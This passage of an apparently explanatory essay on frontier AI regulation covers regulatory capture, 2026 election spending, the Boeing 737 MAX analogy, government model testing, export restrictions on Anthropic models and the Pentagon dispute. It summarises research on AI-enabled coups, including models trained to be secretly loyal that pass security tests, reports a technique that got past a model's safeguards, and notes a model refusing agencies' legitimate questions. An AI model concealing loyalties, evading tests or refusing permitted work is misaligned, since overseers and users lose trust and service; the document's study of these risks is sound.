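The accusation of capture is stronger when it concerns larger rivals. SB 53 put most of its pressure on companies that did less than the leading developers. In 2024, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its own practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. But a safety law is also meant to bring careless developers up to the standard of careful ones. A rule can therefore help Anthropic without being capture, as long as it also serves the public.

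Open models are another weak point in Anthropic's defence. A rule that made developers responsible for shutting down every copy of a model would in effect forbid them to publish weights, and a revenue threshold would not exempt a larger company whose strategy was to publish them. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells access to its models. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", and critics could hold him to that when a bill contains such a shutdown rule.

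Requiring approval before release would also be harder on newcomers than the present laws. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Amodei, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had all come to favour some form of outside testing and certification. Their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process.

Only three of the 2024 interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one expert dismissed the idea because AI developers had not yet found a way to make money. That reasoning is out of date, since they now have billions of dollars in sales to protect.

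### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a connected nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Even with that condition, the gift could free up the nonprofit's other money for campaigns.

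| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the vote. Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier models, lost a Democratic primary in New York City even though his side spent more on the race. The result was 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

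Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its better record doesn't show that its money was more effective. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In Florida the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but endorsed the kind of state regulation its donors oppose.

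This fits Peltzman's version of the theory better than Stigler's. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician who sided openly with the industry risked losing votes. But the two networks need different things from Congress. Supporters of a federal law must get it through both chambers and past the president, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that it would need 60 votes in the Senate, while opponents only have to stop it at one of these stages.

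Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First's $63 million was on the other side. It is more accurate to say that most of the money on both sides came from people who earned it in technology. The public had little say in what these donors fought over, though it may benefit from the dispute.

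### Boeing and the delegation of safety checks

Axios reported that Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a model's release immediately. The FAA, which certifies new airliners, shows that a regulator can keep its legal powers and still miss a danger.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf. They answer to the FAA for their findings, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

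Official investigations showed how the FAA had missed the problem. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a minor change to an existing system. Boeing later made it powerful enough to move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6. The FAA's test pilots knew about the increase, but important certification engineers did not. In 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

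In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that it had found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the agency did not learn of it from them either.

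This could happen without any official being corrupt, because the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design deserved attention. Boeing had commercial reasons to describe MCAS as a minor change, since a major one could have required expensive extra pilot training. A frontier AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. If it received a developer's summary of 200 tests and chose 10 to repeat, the developer would still have decided which 200 to run and how to describe them.

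The crashes also show the value of having more than one regulator. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and European authorities followed on 12 March. The FAA, which was closest to Boeing, waited until 13 March.

### Whether capture is a reason to leave companies alone

Even if AI companies were likely to capture their regulator, regulation could still be better than self-governance. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss distinguish strong from weak capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under strong capture, an industry distorts regulation so much that the public would be better off without it. Under weak capture, the industry gets more than it should, but the public still benefits from having the regulator.

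Suppose, for illustration, that companies propose ten dangerous releases. A strict agency would stop all ten, while one under heavy industry influence might stop only two. With no agency, the companies would make all ten decisions themselves. Company self-governance is the extreme case of capture, because the company is its own regulator.

A captured agency can still be worse than none, in two ways. It can use its power to keep out competitors, which a company cannot do by itself. It can also give people false confidence, as the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX did for passengers. If hospitals stopped checking a model's safety themselves because an agency had approved it, an agency that blocked only two of ten unsafe releases might do more harm than good. Abolishing the FAA would be a strange response to the 737 MAX crashes, though. From 2010 through 2018, only one passenger died in an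 accident on a large American airline. The FAA doesn't deserve all the credit, but the airlines achieved that record despite its closeness to Boeing.

Capture also produces weak rules, or none, at least as readily as strict ones. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture, because the industry uses its influence to wear regulation away. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared it more than excessive rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 signs of industry influence in 100 articles published around four events in AI policy between 2023 and 2025. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. They chose articles from periods of intense lobbying and counted some lawbreaking as capture, so the total is weak evidence of how often companies succeed. But the findings do show that companies often argued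 for fewer rules when they tried to influence policy.

The AI companies that might dominate a regulator may also be the reason there isn't one. Both are possible at once, since Anthropic might be seeking rules that suit it while other companies pay to prevent any.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture the agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals whose income AI threatens could use a central regulator to protect themselves. For example, an agency with power over every use of AI might forbid a cheap and accurate legal assistant because lawyers objected. This is a good argument for a narrow remit, because lawyers would gain nothing from influencing an agency that dealt only with catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

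### Giving outsiders the regulator's information

Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, so a legislature can reduce it. Congress did this for aircraft in December 2020, when it gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act on the agency's behalf and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for research, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on contact between officials and industry, like those campaigners have sought for tobacco.

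These measures try to keep officials independent of the industry. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed having a third party watch the officials. They noticed that regulators get the best results when they cooperate with companies over many years, forgiving small lapses in return for honesty. But the same friendly relationship makes capture easy. Under their solution, tripartism, a public-interest group has the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and go to court to enforce the rules if the regulator won't.

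Suppose a developer tells an AI regulator that its filter stops only 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and promises to improve it within six months. The official trusts the company and agrees to wait. Without a third party, nobody else would know about the agreement. Under tripartism, a public-interest group would have the same test results and could argue for a one-month deadline. If the official ignored a clear breach of the law, the group could sue. A company would then have to win over both the official and the group, and an official who conceded too easily would risk exposure.

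Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to capture the group as well, so they wanted a rival group to be able to replace it if it became too friendly with the industry. A group can also be too hostile and sue over trivial breaches, which would destroy the cooperation that makes the regulator effective.

Tripartism would be harder to apply to frontier AI than to factory safety. A trade union can inspect a guard rail without learning anything valuable to a competitor, but a group that reviews a frontier model's test results might learn things that would help a rival or a criminal. The group would need money for secure premises and for staff who could be prosecuted for leaks. Many of the people rich enough and interested enough to fund it own shares in AI companies.

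## Whether government can act quickly and competently enough

People who doubt that government can regulate frontier AI usually make one of three complaints: legislatures take years to pass laws, agencies may lack people who understand the models, or reviews delay the release of useful products even when the reviewers are good. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because an agency could be expert but slow, or the reverse.

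### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT launched, and the proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
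| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 52 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 64 |

California moved faster, taking 23 months from the first bill to a law in effect. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, Newsom vetoed it, and a weaker successor took effect in January 2026.

AI can change a great deal in two years. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Several estimates from 2026, including Anthropic's and one by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, put the doubling time for such measures at about four months. Over a two-year law, that gives:

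growth = 2^(24 ÷ 4) = 2^6 = 64

If models could complete one-hour tasks when a legislator introduced a bill, they could complete 64-hour tasks when it took effect.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean growth of almost 300 times in two years. At the seven-month rate that METR found for 2019 to 2025, growth would be about 11 times. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Its figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so nobody can tell from these data whether the four-month trend continued through 2026. Even if the length of tasks that models can complete did grow 64 times, the danger would not grow in proportion.

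Rapid progress is mainly a problem for laws that depend on what models can do when they are written. A ban on murder still works after someone invents a new weapon. But if a law required developers to run a particular hacking test, and every new model passed it within a year, the test would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Legislators could start earlier, but then they would know less. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which Trout applied to AI. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that change becomes expensive because businesses and households come to depend on a technology before its effects are obvious. His example was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Cities were rebuilt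 around cars before people understood how cars would change them.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, a legislature might start with a duty to report accidents, which it could easily repeal, and put off a permanent ban on a type of model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks Mythos Preview changed this, and he now wants the government to require testing and have the power to block releases.

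The sequence was convenient for Anthropic, which grew very large before anyone proposed binding rules for it. It is also close to what Collingridge recommended. But transparency laws were supposed to supply the evidence for stricter ones, and New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect when Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough. The evidence that persuaded him came instead from a model Anthropic had built. He worries that even the government's recent steps are at least a year behind the technology.

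### What government evaluators can do

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced it. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking challenges. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

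The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the institute cautioned that the result did not show whether the model could break into a well-defended company. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that progress on its cyber tasks had moved ahead of the earlier trend.

This is good evidence that a state body can employ people who understand frontier models. The evaluators had built their own tests and said clearly what those tests could not measure. But Anthropic gave them access voluntarily, because the institute has no legal power to demand it, and Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model. The institute showed that it could check a company's claim, but it did not have to decide whether a release could go ahead while facing a deadline and a company's objections.

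Few governments have paid for this kind of expertise. The British institute has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI is much smaller. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million to its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, roughly an eighth of the British figure. By comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, spends $122 million on enforcement alone and has asked for $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026).

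CAISI has resources beyond its own budget. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points to a significant concentration of technical expertise at CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The firm adds that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. But other officials made the most important decisions in the summer of 2026.

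### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, and the White House had invited the leaders of the main AI companies to watch. The ceremony was called off after a few last-minute phone calls. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found this remarkable because the draft already disclaimed any power to compel the companies. Jones Walker, a law firm, reports that David Sacks conveyed the objections by phone, and that Trump said the next morning that the order got in the way of America's lead over China.

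Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. The rejected draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allowed up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within the same period, the agencies also had to design a voluntary procedure through which a developer could offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The review would therefore precede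 even a limited release like Project Glasswing. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

For most of that summer, the government had only a plan to have a procedure in place by the beginning of August. The first test came within a week.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

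Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs an export licence for something. *Harvard Law Review's Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users in a group of countries that includes Russia and China. The letter, however, covered all foreign nationals, including civilians in allied countries. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

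Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone does not amount to receiving a technology. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He is now on Anthropic's staff, according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*. A legal technology company sued the government over the order on 23 June.

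Commerce published almost none of the facts behind the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account, though Anthropic also had the most to gain by discrediting the order. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. For one flaw, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not prevent anyone from obtaining this ability.

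The government gave its account a month later, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Kessler may have had classified evidence that explains the difference, but outsiders cannot reconcile the two accounts.

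On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on future releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

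### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned release. On 26 June it gave the model to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked for a phased release, but this time nobody issued a legal order. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that Lutnick telephoned Altman separately even after OpenAI had told senior officials its plans.

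OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but Altman had good reason to expect worse if he refused, because Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks before he agreed. Kessler later told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

Officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use the model to find software flaws, according to DW. OpenAI thought the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. The government published no evidence to the contrary. The delay lasted into early July.

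| | Executive order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | President's authority over agencies; voluntary for companies | Export control law, in a new use | None; a request |
| Stated evidence | General concern about AI and cybersecurity | An unpublished risk evaluation, after Amazon's report | General concern about cyber abilities |
| Duration | Up to 30 days for each model | 18 days | About two weeks |
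| Effect | A procedure due in August | Both models off worldwide, then a stricter filter | Release limited to about 20 companies at first |

### Whether these interventions were quick or erratic

The events of the summer showed that government can keep up with a release. The Commerce Department restricted two models three days after they came out, without waiting for Congress. It also got a new safeguard and promises of early access in under three weeks, much less time than any frontier AI law took.

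But the government's problem in June was timing and process rather than speed. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government and the UK institute to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials could have objected then, when a delay would have inconvenienced far fewer people. Instead, on a Friday evening after the launch, they sent a letter that did not explain their concern. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

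On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what it had to do to regain access, and who would decide. An agency with a published procedure would have had to answer most of these questions before it acted.

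Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standardised way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies. Commerce imposed a worldwide restriction and lifted it after Anthropic changed a filter. It could instead have told Anthropic to fix the filter within a week, or limited the order to users in the countries named in its own rule.

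A standing procedure can be fast. Chinese and European authorities grounded the 737 MAX within two days of its second crash, using powers they already had. Airlines also knew what grounding meant and who could end it. AI developers and their customers had no such knowledge during the June episodes, which Axios described as improvised regulation.

Anthropic and several partners have proposed a scale that could help officials judge the severity of a method for getting past a model's safeguards. They would score how much the method adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. Anthropic should not score its own case, but officials could adopt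 a similar scale, run the comparison themselves and publish the result.

Commerce's actions can be viewed more generously. Officials had a report that the public version of a very dangerous model might be unsafe, and Collingridge would probably have approved of risking a mistaken suspension, which is easy to reverse. This would justify a suspension of a few days while CAISI checked the report. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify, since Anthropic's comparison needed only a handful of existing models.

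### The cost of waiting

Even a well-run review delays a model's benefits. The hypothetical model described earlier was worth $40 billion to society but could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. If its benefits arrived evenly over one year before a successor replaced it, a 30-day delay would cost about $3.3 billion. The review would justify that cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 3,000. Reviewing a minor update with no new dangerous abilities would almost certainly cost more than it saved.

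A queue would delay models more than the review itself. Suppose an agency can review 10 models a year and developers submit 15. After two years, 10 models are waiting, and a new one has to wait a year for its review to start, although each review takes only about five weeks. Hiring more reviewers or examining fewer models would shorten the wait more than setting a shorter legal deadline that the staff couldn't meet.

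Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators, and he fears that AI will help design so many drugs that they overwhelm the system. He wants looser rules for those drugs and stricter ones for frontier models. This difference is easier to justify if he is right that AI will make drugs' effects easier to predict, because nobody can yet predict the effects of a new frontier model very well.

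### Competition with China

Trump's reason for dropping the May draft was that China would catch up if American models had to wait for approval and Chinese models didn't. This is the most common political objection to reviews.

How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on what a review stops and for how long. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and every model waits 30 days before release. The developers can keep training the next model during the wait, so the delays don't add up. American customers would get each model a month later, and the lead in released products would shrink once, from six months to five. The lead in the laboratory would shrink only if the developers earned less or learned less from users. A year-long wait would eliminate the lead in released products.

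A rule that interferes with research could do much more damage than one that only delays a release. The Commerce Department's June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models, which a 30-day review before release would not have done. The administration had earlier called a voluntary review a threat to American leadership, and by that reasoning its own order was a greater threat.

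The objection is strongest when a Chinese model already has the ability that worries officials. If Kimi K2.7 could write the same attack code as Fable 5, restricting Fable 5 hurt its honest users, while attackers only had to switch models. If no Chinese model has the ability yet, whether attackers get it depends on the American release. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract its models' abilities, so an early public release might help them catch up. A short delay to improve the safeguards could therefore also help protect the American lead.

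### Laws that an agency can update

Legislators can avoid some of the delay by writing the aim into law and leaving the tests to an agency. A law might forbid the release of a model that gives an ordinary criminal substantial new help in attacking hospitals or power grids. The agency would choose the tests for this and could replace them every few months as models improved. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, wants regulators to be able to update the requirements for the largest companies "as the technology evolves" and wants accredited private organisations to do much of the checking.

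Existing rules partly work this way. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change, without new legislation, the computing threshold above which a model's developer has extra duties. Trump's June order left the definition of a covered model to the National Security Agency.

Delegating to an agency also has difficulties. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to state clearly what the agency may change. Deciding how much extra help to a criminal counts as "substantial" is also partly a political choice. If Congress left it entirely to the agency, unelected officials would set the level of risk the public must accept.

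An agency may also not use the flexibility it has. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the Bureau of Industry and Security had not acted on a letter from October 2025. In the letter, four committee chairmen had named high-risk sectors, such as undersea cables, for the bureau to address with its existing powers over information and communications technology. The bureau can also add foreign companies to its export blacklist without a new law. According to a think tank's figures cited by S&P Global, it had added none since that October, its longest gap since 2008. When another member asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

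## Whether state control puts the same power in one official's hands

A government that regulates frontier AI also has its own uses for it. The president who appoints the regulator also commands the armed forces and directs the intelligence agencies, and both want the best models. Some opponents of regulation therefore fear that it would shift decisions from a company's chief executive to someone more dangerous.

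### Checks on a company and checks on a state

The strongest form of the objection is that a government in control of frontier models would face fewer checks than any company does. If a company misuses a frontier model, its victims can sue, prosecutors can charge its managers, legislators can ban the practice, and customers can leave. People wronged by a government can sue too, but they depend on the same government to obey the judgment, and they can't switch to another one without emigrating. A government also has police and usually an army, while a chief executive has neither.

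Voters can replace a president, a check that most chief executives don't face. This argument from legitimacy has force, but elections come only every four years, and a president who could use AI to watch his opponents might weaken that check before the next election.

The objection applies more to an official who can use a model that nobody else has than to one who can only block releases. Blocking a release may deprive people of a useful model, but it doesn't let the official direct the model against them, so it is a much less dangerous power. In practice, though, the power to block releases can help an official get access to a model, because a company that needs his approval has good reason to offer it. Anthropic agreed to work with officials on future releases while the Commerce Department's June restriction on its models was in force.

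The case against leaving decisions about frontier AI to one company's chief executive also applies to leaving them to one president. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). But even a strong and smart president can misjudge a model, and he has a political interest in how people use it.

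On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). When Trump signed the White House accord, he said he would choose someone to oversee it, so the force's remit appears to include the companies' voluntary promises. No act of Congress gives the force power over developers, but Clayton's appointment gives oversight to an official whose agencies are the developers' customers. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

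### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

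A head of state could replace his staff with AI systems that obeyed only him. A company leader could train a model to be secretly loyal to her and sell it to the army, where it would pass the security tests and later act on her behalf. Either could also keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to gain power gradually.

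Surveillance shows why the number of people involved matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government wants to spy illegally on 10 million citizens. One analyst can follow 100 of them, and each analyst independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling a journalist. The government needs 100,000 analysts, and the chance that all of them stay silent is:

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000

If AI did the analysts' work under 20 supervisors, the chance that nobody talked would be 99.8%.

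Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the most serious scenarios need AI that is more capable and reliable than today's. The paper therefore argues that a coup could happen but doesn't show that one is likely. It also gives no reason to prefer companies to governments, since both could misuse exclusive access. Davidson and his co-authors want companies to ban such misuse, check models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

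It is hard to both share the best systems and withhold dangerous ones. If only Anthropic and the government could use a model, it would be harder for criminals to misuse but easier for officials to misuse. For example, early government review under Trump's June executive order protects the public from a premature release, but it also briefly gives officials access that the public lacks.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

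The fullest public account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

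In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

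Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits or designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Lin pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the second implied that it was a danger to it.

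Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months for departments that needed time. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no company that dealt with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A cleaning company with a contract at an army base, for example, could not have used Claude to write its advertisements. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

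### Who should decide how the military uses AI

A democracy's army should not need a supplier's permission to carry out a lawful order. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Critics of company self-governance make much the same argument about model releases.

The Pentagon also worried that a commander under missile attack could not wait for a company to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

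The reply is that a supplier can lawfully refuse to sell a product for certain purposes, just as the government can refuse to buy it. Anthropic's limits covered only its own models. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic could therefore keep Claude out of a surveillance programme but could not stop the programme itself.

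The strength of that reply depends on how many suppliers there are. If all five leading American developers insisted on the same two limits, their executives would have a near-veto over military policy that Congress had allowed. If none of them set limits, existing law would be the only restriction, and the officials who wanted to use the model would be the first to interpret that law. Congress is also elected and could settle the matter by writing Anthropic's two limits into law or rejecting them.

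### Two courts, two laws and opposite results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Lin provisionally blocked Hegseth's sanctions in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and complained about its dealings with the press. Yet the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

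On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sensitive defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
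| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious errors | Harmless error |
| Result | Wider sanctions permanently blocked | Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

The second law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, for the majority, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

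The courts also read some of the same facts differently. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the Centers had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object to that use.

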